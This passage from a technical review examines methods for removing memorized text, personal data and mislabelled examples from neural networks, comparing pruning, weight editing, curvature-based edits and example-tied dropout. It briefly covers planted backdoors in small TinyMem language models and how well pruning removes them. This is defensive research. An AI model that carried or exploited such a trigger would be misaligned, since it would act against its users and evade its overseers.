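These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Stoehr and colleagues score a removal by counting the correct tokens before the first mistake, so a wrong first token lowers the score from 50 to 0. As with the exact-match test, a tiny change to the weights can stop a recitation while most of the memory survives. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who tested unlearning methods more severely and found that the methods often failed to remove the memorized text and made the model worse in other ways.

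The comparison with random weights also doesn't show that the paragraph is stored in the weights with the largest gradients. Those are, by definition, the weights where a small change has the largest effect on the objective, so changing them for ten steps should work better than changing random weights, wherever the paragraph is stored. The experiment does show that changing a small part of the network is enough to interrupt a recitation.

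Exact matching is unreliable even on an unmodified model. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the passages they sampled from a published list of text that Pythia models have memorized. They suspect small numerical differences between computers, because the model failed on only a few tokens. The token accuracy that Chang and colleagues used avoids this problem, but a model can predict some tokens correctly without having memorized the passage. If accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, the remaining 40% could come from memorization or from what any good model would guess. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model that never saw the passage.

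### Removing weights instead of neurons

In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways to prevent or remove memorization, including the five from the deletion test. They built TinyMem, a collection of models small enough to test with little compute, and planted errors in them so that they knew exactly what each model had memorized.

Some TinyMem models learn number sequences in which each number is calculated from the one before, for example by multiplying it by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after division. Others learn Wikipedia text. The planted errors are either noise, where some tokens in a sequence are off by one, or a backdoor, where a trigger makes the model repeat one token until the sequence ends. The researchers measure how many of the altered sequences the model reproduces and how well it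 performs on normal data.

Six of the methods remove individual weights instead of whole neurons. One adapts the greedy search that Maini and colleagues used on images. Another, Subnet, learns an on-off switch for every weight to find a small set that produces the memorized sequences, then deletes that set. BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that are important for other sequences.

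The table shows results for four-layer models, averaged over three training runs. The fine-tuning row is for models trained further on all the normal data plus corrected versions of the altered sequences.

| Method | Number sequences with noise: % memorized | Accuracy (%) | Text with backdoor: % memorized | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.7 | 97.0 | 100 | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 | 94.7 | 100 | 63.0 |
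| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 87.7 | 100 | 63.1 |
| Greedy search | 6.0 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 105.2 |
| Subnet | 0.8 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 | 96.1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 97.0 | 0 | 57.9 |

BalancedSubnet was clearly the best of the pruning methods. On the number sequences with a backdoor, both it and Subnet, which lacks the penalty, removed nearly all the memorization, but accuracy was 96.8% with BalancedSubnet and 61.6% with Subnet.

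None of the five neuron methods removed the backdoor from the text model. Hard Concrete had removed it almost completely from the number model while barely affecting accuracy, so the backdoor itself can't fully explain the failure. Success on one small model therefore does not reliably predict success on another, even when the planted error is of the same kind. Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested Pythia models, where removing weights again reduced memorization more than removing neurons did.

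Fine-tuning did at least as well as BalancedSubnet in both settings, but pruning with BalancedSubnet was faster. It took about 6 seconds instead of 27 on the number model with noise, and 15 minutes instead of an hour on the text model with a backdoor. Fine-tuning also needs corrected versions of the memorized sequences or a large amount of normal data, which the owner of a model may not have.

Methods based on curvature remove directions in the weight matrices rather than single weights, which may also be the wrong unit to remove. Each direction can combine many weights.

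### Personal data in known weights

Chang and colleagues' injection test stored a single sentence by training the model on that sentence alone. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more realistic version in *LACUNA*, where a model memorizes personal data while continuing to train on normal text.

They generated no fixed answer from existing attribution methods, because that would be circular. If one method decides where a memory is and a second method agrees, the two could be wrong in the same way. Instead, they decided where the data would go before the model saw it:

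1. They took profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. For each group, they chose a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.
3. They continued to train OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them.
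4. They asked unlearning methods to remove the data of three groups and keep the data of the other three.

The models kept their general abilities, scoring close to the originals on four standard benchmarks. Yet leading unlearning methods did not target the right weights with useful precision, even when the model stopped outputting the data. Attacks designed to recover the data also tended to succeed. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient method should change, it removed the data more thoroughly than the leading methods and resisted the attacks better.

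This is good evidence that a model can stop disclosing a fact still in its weights, but weaker evidence about where facts end up in ordinary training. The chosen weights are scattered at random, so about 15% of the weights in a typical neuron belong to the three groups the model should forget. A method that deletes whole neurons could therefore hardly score better than chance, even if neurons are a sensible unit in normal models. The exposure was also extreme, since text and questions about invented people made up about 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens.

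### Pruning neurons that leak names

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, had more success pruning whole neurons, but they tried to remove a kind of information, people's names, rather than single passages. They fine-tuned five language models on legal cases, restaurant and business reviews, or synthetic records. For each model, they trained a second copy on the same records with the personal data replaced by made-up values, so that the copy learned the subject matter but not the original names.

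They then scored each neuron by how much it pushed the first model's internal representation of a record away from the twin's. To exclude neurons that do this for reasons unrelated to names, they computed the same contribution with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]" in the record. If $C$ is the contribution with the real name and $C'$ the contribution with the placeholder, the score is

$$S=\frac{C-C'}{|C|+|C'|+\epsilon}$$

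where $\epsilon$ is a constant that keeps tiny contributions from getting high scores. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a neuron that contributes 3 with the name and 1 without it scores 0.5, and so does one that contributes 0.3 and 0.1. Without this scaling, a few very active neurons would dominate the ranking.

Pruning 1.6% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B, chosen from both feed-forward and attention layers, reduced the number of real names an attacker could extract for the legal cases from 126 to 9. Pruning the same number of neurons at random in each layer left 80. For the synthetic records, the number fell from 474 to 59, while random pruning left 489. Perplexity on unseen text rose by about 16% for the legal cases and fell by about 14% for the synthetic records.

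The results were worse on smaller Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same amount of pruning multiplied perplexity on the reviews by 12. On the synthetic records, random pruning protected that model nearly as well and did less harm to its predictions.

In both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of the selected neurons were also in the lower half of the network for the synthetic records but in the upper half for the legal cases. Pruning to stop leaks of names left leaks of places and organizations largely unchanged. Addresses and quotations in GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern, in which related memories shared neurons that unrelated ones did not. Removing one kind of private data may therefore be easier than removing one person's private data.

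### Changing what a neuron adds

If a neuron contributes to several memories and to ordinary text, switching it off removes all its contributions at once. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the neuron's activation alone and change its output vector $v_i$, so the neuron still responds to the same inputs but no longer supports a particular token.

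The method first finds feed-forward layers that strongly support the next memorized token, and then the neurons in them that contribute most. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $u_t$, and the product $u_t^\top v_i$ measures how much the neuron's output vector favors that token. The ideal edit would change this product for the memorized token and leave it the same for all others. That is generally impossible, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an output vector has dimensions. The method therefore finds the closest approximation by least squares:

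$$\Delta v_i=\delta_i\,(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t$$

Here $W_U$ contains the vectors $u_t$ of all tokens, and $\delta_i$ is the change the researchers request. The edit achieves only a fraction $c_t=u_t^\top(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t$ of the request. Across the vocabulary, these fractions sum to the number of dimensions, so they average about 8% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens.

This is why Hakimi and colleagues request a change that looks far too large. If an active neuron supports the memorized token with a strength of 1, they request a strength of −20, a change of −21. If 8% of that change takes effect, the actual change is about −1.7, and the neuron ends up opposing the token with a strength of about 0.7. For a token where less than about 5% takes effect, the neuron would still support it.

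They tested the method on passages that OLMo-7B recites. A quick search that supplied the correct text at every step found 6,831 candidates, but the model produced only 634 of them when it had to continue from its own words. For each of these 634, they made at most five edits and then let the model generate 21 continuations, some with random sampling. At least one continuation still closely matched the memorized text for 24.45% of the passages, compared with 32.02% for REVS, an earlier editing method that made about 75 times as many changes. (The 634 passages include 240 that the researchers had used while developing their method.)

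Nearly a quarter of the passages came back after a few more attempts with the same prompt. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their edits suppress a passage, not that they remove the information behind it.

### Intervening at selected tokens

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, don't change the weights at all. They alter the model's internal state during generation, and only at tokens where it seems to be reciting. To find such tokens in the training data, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text:

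$$\omega_t=\log p_{\text{model}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict the word "is", so its score is near zero. The digits get a high score if only one of the models has memorized them. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive score. This fits Huang and colleagues' view that a model can produce much of a memorized passage through ordinary language ability and needs a specific memory for only some of its tokens.

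Before generation, the researchers use the scores to find two directions in the model's internal state, one that signals a high-scoring token and one that makes the memorized token less likely, so the reference model isn't needed during generation. When the signal passes a threshold, they subtract a correction along the second direction. On four benchmarks, this reduced memorization about as well as strong alternatives, with 10 to 100 times less computation than methods that need optimization. But anyone who has the weights can leave out the correction, so it protects only against people who use the model through its owner.

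### Removing attention heads

All the methods so far look for parts of the model that matter to the memories. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead remove attention heads that the model can do without and check what happens to the memories. They give every head an on-off gate and train the gates to switch off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They don't use the memorized passages to choose which heads to remove.

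In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The model still recited 473 of the 5,540 passages it had previously recited from a 32-token prompt, a reduction of 91.5%. Perplexity on WikiText articles not used to train the gates improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random choices. The model then recited only 330 passages, fewer than after targeted pruning, but its perplexity on WikiText rose to 146.82. It recited less because it could barely predict English. In the two Pythia models, random pruning mostly left more memorized passages than targeted pruning did, and it more than doubled perplexity.

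The figure of 330 may be unreliable. In another experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads with a different benchmark and removed only 558 of them. Their random control for GPT-2 XL has the same memorization counts in both experiments for prompts of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, which is very unlikely unless they copied one set of figures from the other. The damage to the model's predictions is clear in both experiments.

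The 91.5% reduction also overstates how much the model forgot, because reciting a passage requires getting 32 tokens in a row right. If the model got each token right 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 8.5% of the passages, which is the share that survived. The removal could therefore have made the model forget as few as one memorized token in 14.

Before pruning, the model's predictions were unusually confident on memorized text. The average margin, meaning the gap between its scores for the best and second-best tokens, was 7.68 on memorized passages and 2.02 on other text. Mislabelled images have smaller margins than clean ones, so the explanation that memories are easy to remove because their margins are small does not apply to passages. Pruning halved the margin on memorized passages, to 3.86, and lowered it only slightly on other text, to 1.76.

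Pruning with each benchmark removed a different set of heads, and both removals greatly reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that the memories are distributed over the attention heads instead of depending on a few of them. The model still predicted Wikipedia text well after losing most of its heads, but the researchers chose which heads to remove to preserve that ability. Each set of gates preserves performance on the benchmark used to train it, and removing 61% of the heads may well have damaged abilities that neither benchmark measures.

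## Removing directions in the weights instead of neurons

A network doesn't necessarily store one thing in each neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of input, which researchers call polysemanticity. Chang and colleagues also found that a single memory in GPT-2 XL can depend on neurons in many layers. Deleting a neuron can therefore damage unrelated abilities while leaving most of the memory in place. For such reasons, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers increasingly study directions, which are patterns across many neurons.

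Weights also have directions. A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs, and it can always be written as a sum of simple components of the form $u v^\top$. Each component measures how much of the pattern $v$ is in the input and adds that much of the pattern $u$ to the output. Deleting one component changes many weights slightly without switching off any neuron. Frequency filtration removed parts of neurons in a similar way, but it relied on knowing that modular addition can be solved with waves. For ordinary text or photographs, researchers need a criterion that doesn't depend on knowing what the rule looks like. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the curvature of the loss as that criterion.

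### Curvature in a model with two weights

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. It is the second derivative of the loss along that direction, and the matrix of all the second derivatives is called the Hessian. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it.

Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1=5$ and $w_2=-2$, and 1,000 training examples. For 999 ordinary examples, the loss is $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. For one memorized example, it is $10(w_1-w_2-7)^2$, which depends only on their difference. Both losses are currently zero. The curvatures are:

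| Direction | Ordinary example | Memorized example | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights up equally | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| One up, the other down equally | 0 | 40 | 0.04 |

On its own, the memorized example has the sharpest curvature in the table. But averaged over all 1,000 examples, the direction it depends on is about 100 times flatter than the other direction, because none of the remaining examples depend on it.

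Earlier studies measured the loss on one example at a time and found that it was sharply curved for memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues reconcile their method with this finding by explaining that different memorized examples depend on different directions, so their curvatures don't add up in the average. The average loss stays sharply curved along the directions that implement a general rule, because many examples share them.

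We can delete the flat direction by writing the weights as $(5,-2)=(1.5,\,1.5)+(3.5,\,-3.5)$ and dropping the second part. The sum is still 3, so the ordinary examples still have zero loss, but the loss on the memorized example rises to 490. Deleting a single weight would harm the ordinary examples too. Setting $w_1$ to zero raises the loss on each ordinary example to 25, and setting $w_2$ to zero raises it to 4.

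### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its Hessian has 1.6 quadrillion entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the list of inputs to the weight matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. In this example, $A$ and $G$ together have 116 million entries. *CrispEdit* (2026), which uses K-FAC to edit language models, points out that the edit can use these two matrices without building the large one.

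The eigenvectors of $A$ are input patterns $v_j$, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure how strong each pattern is on average. The eigenvectors of $G$ are output patterns $u_i$, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how sensitive the loss is to each one. The component $u_iv_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which is high when its input pattern is common or strong and the loss is sensitive to its output pattern.

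K-FAC multiplies two averages, which ignores any correlation between the quantities being averaged. If an output pattern matters a great deal, but only on the few inputs that contain a certain pattern, K-FAC will underestimate the curvature. This could easily happen with a memorized example.

Strictly speaking, $F_W$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights change. It equals the expected Hessian when the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions. Merullo and colleagues sample the labels this way, so the estimate needs text but no list of memorized passages.

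### Deleting the flat components

The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute $A$ and $G$ for each feed-forward weight matrix.
2. Find the eigenvectors and rewrite the matrix as $W=\sum_{ij}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$, where $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
3. Rank the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep components from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest.

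Suppose the output patterns have eigenvalues of 8 and 2 and the input patterns have eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Multiplying each output eigenvalue by each input eigenvalue gives the curvatures of the four components, which are 72, 18, 8 and 2. Keeping 60% of the total curvature requires only the first component, so the edit can delete the other three, which is 75% of the components rather than 40%.

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In the larger model, they kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these settings by trying many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorized. Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, acknowledges this use of labelled examples in its explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

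Before any weights were edited, the flattest half of the input patterns at the input to layer 22 responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, and the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Memorized and other text therefore both use flat and steep directions, but in different proportions.

### How much the language model forgot

The researchers compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, the best pruning method that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, on two sets of memorized text. The first contained passages from the training data, and the model had to continue a 64-token prompt with the exact next 48 tokens. BalancedSubnet had trained on a separate half of these passages. The second contained 512 historical quotations that neither method had used, and the model had to produce the last eight tokens. The table shows the results for the model with 7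 billion weights.

| Method | Passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet did, with slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC is therefore preferable for stopping a model from reciting anything, but not for removing one document while keeping the famous quotations.

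Exact matching also makes the edit look more thorough than it is. On the passages, the K-FAC model's output needed changes to about 34 of the 48 tokens, on average, to match the memorized text, compared with about 41 for BalancedSubnet. When the researchers altered the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for K-FAC. The edited model no longer recited the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel correctly, but it still completed the opening of the preamble to the US Constitution. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to remove memories fully, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

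The edit in the last row of the table uses a singular value decomposition instead of curvature. This method also splits a matrix into components, but it orders them by their size in the matrix and needs no data. Deleting the smallest ones from layer 21 worked about as well as K-FAC. In the smaller model, K-FAC did better on the quotations. The model still recited 27.7% of them after K-FAC, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit. The singular-value edit also produced a few strange continuations. Still, the results for the larger model only weakly support the claim that curvature in particular identifies memorized text.

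### Mislabelled images

The case for using curvature to choose which directions to remove is stronger for image models. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with 10% of the labels randomized. They then edited the feed-forward matrices in the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping the directions that account for 75% of the curvature.

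| Method | Mislabelled, wrong labels | Mislabelled, true labels | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Singular values | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

Both edits removed the same share of the false labels, but K-FAC recovered more of the true ones. Its recovery rate of 66.5% is not far below the validation accuracy of 71.7%, which is roughly the rate that perfect removal would give. Validation accuracy also rose by almost five points, but stayed below the 77.2% of a network trained without false labels. The researchers don't report accuracy on the clean training images, so any loss there is unknown.

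In the vision transformers, stronger weight decay typically made the steep and flat directions differ more in how they responded to memorized and clean images. Stronger weight decay also removed the memorizing neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks.

### Which abilities suffered

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited language model on a range of standard benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of them.

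| Task | No edit | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
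| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

On the highlighted benchmarks, the edited model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that supplied the facts, 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The small gains in logic may be due to chance. On a version of the deduction task with seven objects instead of three, accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

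The trivia results are a useful control because they separate knowing an answer from reading and responding to the question. Supplying the article reduced the loss from 13 points to 4, so the edit mostly damaged the model's recall. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the averaging argument, because fewer training examples depend on the weights that store a rare fact.

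The arithmetic errors were also quite specific. One word problem asks for the total sheep in three cities. The edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

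### Is arithmetic narrow or just fragile?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on directions that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorized the individual sums. In the edited layers, two-digit addition and subtraction used the flat directions more than ordinary text did. Tasks that survived the edit used them less than memorized text did. Goodfire compares this to people relying on memorized multiplication tables.

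A simpler explanation is that arithmetic tolerates less error than most tasks. A slightly disturbed model can choose a different word and still write a good sentence, but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model represents the carry in an addition as a continuous quantity and makes an error when internal noise pushes this quantity past a threshold. If so, a small disturbance could change a digit without damaging anything else.

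Edits that don't involve curvature can also damage arithmetic. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing whole layers near the middle of Qwen and Llama models made them much worse at 200 simple arithmetic problems, even when they had to produce only the first token of the answer. We would expect this if arithmetic were fragile, but also if the removed layers did most of the computation for it.

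The comparison with BalancedSubnet suggests that fragility doesn't fully explain the loss of arithmetic ability. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did, but it lowered accuracy on multi-step arithmetic by only 2 points, compared with 17.6 for K-FAC. If any disturbance of that size were enough to break arithmetic, both edits should have done similar damage. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because BalancedSubnet changed different weights and penalizes damage to ordinary text during training.

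Even if K-FAC removes something that arithmetic specifically needs, it may not be a store of memorized sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for numbers, days and months. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* places the mechanism in layer 18 and describes how it adds remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, using circular patterns like the waves in modular addition. The researchers call their account incomplete because they had to strengthen these patterns to many times their natural size to change the answers. Their account also concerns a different model from the one Merullo and colleagues edited.

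Such a mechanism could handle any sum and still have low average curvature, because most text contains no sums. In the two-weight example, the calculation would be the same if the thousandth example were the only arithmetic problem in the data instead of a memorized passage. Average curvature measures how many examples depend on a direction and how strongly, so a rarely used rule can score as low as a memorized passage. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions may contain precise and sophisticated structure.

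Two further experiments would help explain why the edit harms arithmetic. One would estimate curvature on text full of arithmetic and repeat the edit. If arithmetic has a general mechanism that ordinary text rarely uses, its directions should now have high curvature, and the edit should keep them. The other would add random changes to the same weight matrices until perplexity rose as much as it did after the edit, and check whether arithmetic performance fell as much.

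### A test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without K-FAC, using networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy, some with 10% of the labels wrong and others with 500 randomly labeled images of random noise added. They then kept only the steepest directions in the weights and varied how many they kept.

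The main result held in the first layer of the network trained on noise images. When the researchers kept about 45 directions there, the network classified real photographs nearly as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off lowered accuracy on noise images while preserving it on photographs. The edit therefore works only in some layers, which fits with Merullo and colleagues having to search for good layers.

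With false labels, the separation was clearest when Bernstein and colleagues estimated curvature from clean examples only. Including mislabelled examples weakened the separation in some layers and made it break down when they edited all the layers together. This is a practical problem, because anyone who knew which examples were clean would already know which labels to fix.

The results also only partly support the averaging argument. In the network trained on noise images, real photographs contributed most to the steep directions and noise images to the flat ones, as expected. In the network trained on false labels, mislabelled and clean images contributed in the same ratio to steep and flat directions. One likely reason is that a mislabelled frog still looks like a frog, so the network processes it with largely the same features it uses for other frogs.

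In a third experiment, small transformers received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to infer the rule to predict the next number. When trained on few rules, they first learned to infer new rules and later memorized the training rules. Keeping only the steep directions in the middle feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to the attention layer beside it made the transformers worse.

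To explain why such an edit can help or harm, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model with $r$ informative features and $d$ random ones. The random features act like a barcode, since they tell examples apart but are useless for predicting the correct label. Fitted to $n$ examples with noisy labels, the model uses the barcodes to reproduce some of the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

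$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise and $n-r$ must exceed $d+1$. With 1,000 examples and 10 informative features, the improvement is about $0.11\sigma^2$ for 100 barcode features and $1.02\sigma^2$ for 500.

The formula assumes that the edit can separate the barcodes from the informative features. If each barcode feature has a variance of 1, an informative feature with a variance below $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$ mixes with them, and deleting the flat directions removes part of it too. With 500 barcode features, this threshold is about 1.71. When few labels are wrong, the model performs best with no directions deleted. In a language model, rare facts and arithmetic may be weak features of this kind, useful but hard to distinguish from noise.

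### Removing chosen memories

Bernstein and colleagues state that this kind of edit doesn't let anyone choose which training examples a network forgets. It weakens memorization in bulk. Someone applying it can choose the layers and the cut-off, but can't target a particular person's phone number for removal.

The researchers also tried a more selective variant, which computes the Fisher information for one image and deletes its steepest directions. After this, a mislabelled image got its true label more often than its false one, and a clean image kept its label more often than a mislabelled image did. When they deleted nine directions for one mislabelled image, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled images as a group their false labels, while test accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.4%. The noise images were less separable, and deleting nine directions for one of them lowered accuracy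 on the whole set to 75.6%.

Other methods let the user choose what to remove by supplying examples of it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, compute a part of each weight matrix that belongs to a chosen concept and subtract it:

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ measure how strongly each input pattern occurs in examples of the concept and in other examples, and $\dagger$ is a generalized inverse. If a pattern has a strength of 9 in the first group and 1 in the second, and doesn't overlap with other patterns, $W^+$ contains 90% of the weights' response to it. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting $W^+$ for one class erased that class and left the other nine intact. But removing a class such as "cat", which has thousands of examples, is a different problem from removing one mislabelled cat image.

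*CurvDelta* (2026) trains a model to learn or forget chosen material while changing the weights only in directions that are flat for the data to be preserved. On two unlearning benchmarks, this improved the trade-off between forgetting the chosen material and keeping the rest. The protection depends on what the preserved data contains, so abilities that rarely appear there, possibly including arithmetic, could still suffer.

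## Assigning memorization to chosen neurons during training

The methods described so far look for a memory after a network has stored it, and many of them damage other things the network has learned because those share neurons or weights with the memory. Researchers have also tried choosing which neurons will hold the memories before training, training the network so that the memories collect there, and then switching those neurons off. In tests on image classifiers and language models, this removed memorized random wrong labels almost completely and memorized passages partly.

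### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues developed the first of these methods, example-tied dropout, after their search for the neurons behind single images. Unlike in ordinary dropout, the set of neurons that it switches off depends on the training example and never changes:

1. In each layer, choose a fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons to stay on for every example. These are the shared neurons.
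2. Give each training example a fixed random set of the remaining neurons. A second fraction, $p_{\text{mem}}$, determines the size of the set.
3. Whenever an example comes up in training, run it through the shared neurons and its own set, with all the others off.
4. After training, switch off everything except the shared neurons.

Each image has its own combination of tied channels, but these combinations overlap a great deal. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 30 are shared, and each image gets 14 of the other 70. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of those 70 channels is on for about 10,000 images, and two images typically have about three tied channels in common.

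*Memorization Sinks*, which adapts the method to language models, explains why memories should collect in the tied neurons. When the network trains on an image of a frog mislabelled "truck", all the active neurons shift slightly towards "truck" for that image. Training on the other frog images then pushes the shared neurons back towards "frog". Each tied channel is on for only a fifth of those images, so much less of its shift gets undone. Whatever the frogs have in common builds up in the shared neurons because every frog image reinforces it there.

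### Switching off the tied neurons

Maini and colleagues added example-tied dropout after each layer of a ResNet-9 and trained it on three datasets with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Tied neurons | Clean | Mislabelled, wrong labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.9 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 90.8 | 3.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | On | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
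| MNIST | Off | 99.2 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | On | 99.9 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| SVHN | Off | 95.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 |

The CIFAR-10 training set had 45,000 clean images and 5,000 mislabelled ones. Switching off the tied neurons made the network forget about 4,800 of the wrong labels, but it also began to misclassify about 4,100 clean images, most of them ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Forgetting only the 5,000 wrong labels would have left accuracy on all the training labels at 90%, but it fell to 82%. The network classified about 340 more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

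The 3.1% is close to the 1.9% expected from a network with no memory of the false labels. A network with 82.7% test accuracy misclassifies about 17.3% of new images, and because each false label was chosen at random from nine wrong classes, one mistake in nine would match it by chance. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 0.1% for MNIST, where the measured figures were 1.4% and 0.1%. The network's answers therefore showed almost no remaining memory of the false labels.

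On two of the three datasets, the shared neurons still seem to have memorized some correctly labelled images. If they had learned only what images of a class have in common, they would do no better on clean training images than on test images. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 90.8% on clean training images and 82.7% on test images, a difference equivalent to about 3,600 of the 45,000 clean images. The difference was about six points on SVHN, and there was none on MNIST. The shared neurons may retain some clean images because a correct label conflicts less with the rest of its class, so other images do less to erase it from those neurons.

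Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) apply the method to larger networks in *FairDropout*. They acknowledge that they only assume the shared neurons memorize less. The CIFAR-10 figures are compatible with this assumption, but they also indicate that the shared neurons still do some memorizing.

### How many neurons to share

Maini and colleagues also tried 12 combinations of the two fractions on CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy on the training images after switching off the tied neurons.

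| $p_{\text{gen}}$ | Clean ($p_{\text{mem}}=0.1$) | Wrong labels ($p_{\text{mem}}=0.1$) | Clean ($p_{\text{mem}}=0.2$) | Wrong labels ($p_{\text{mem}}=0.2$) |
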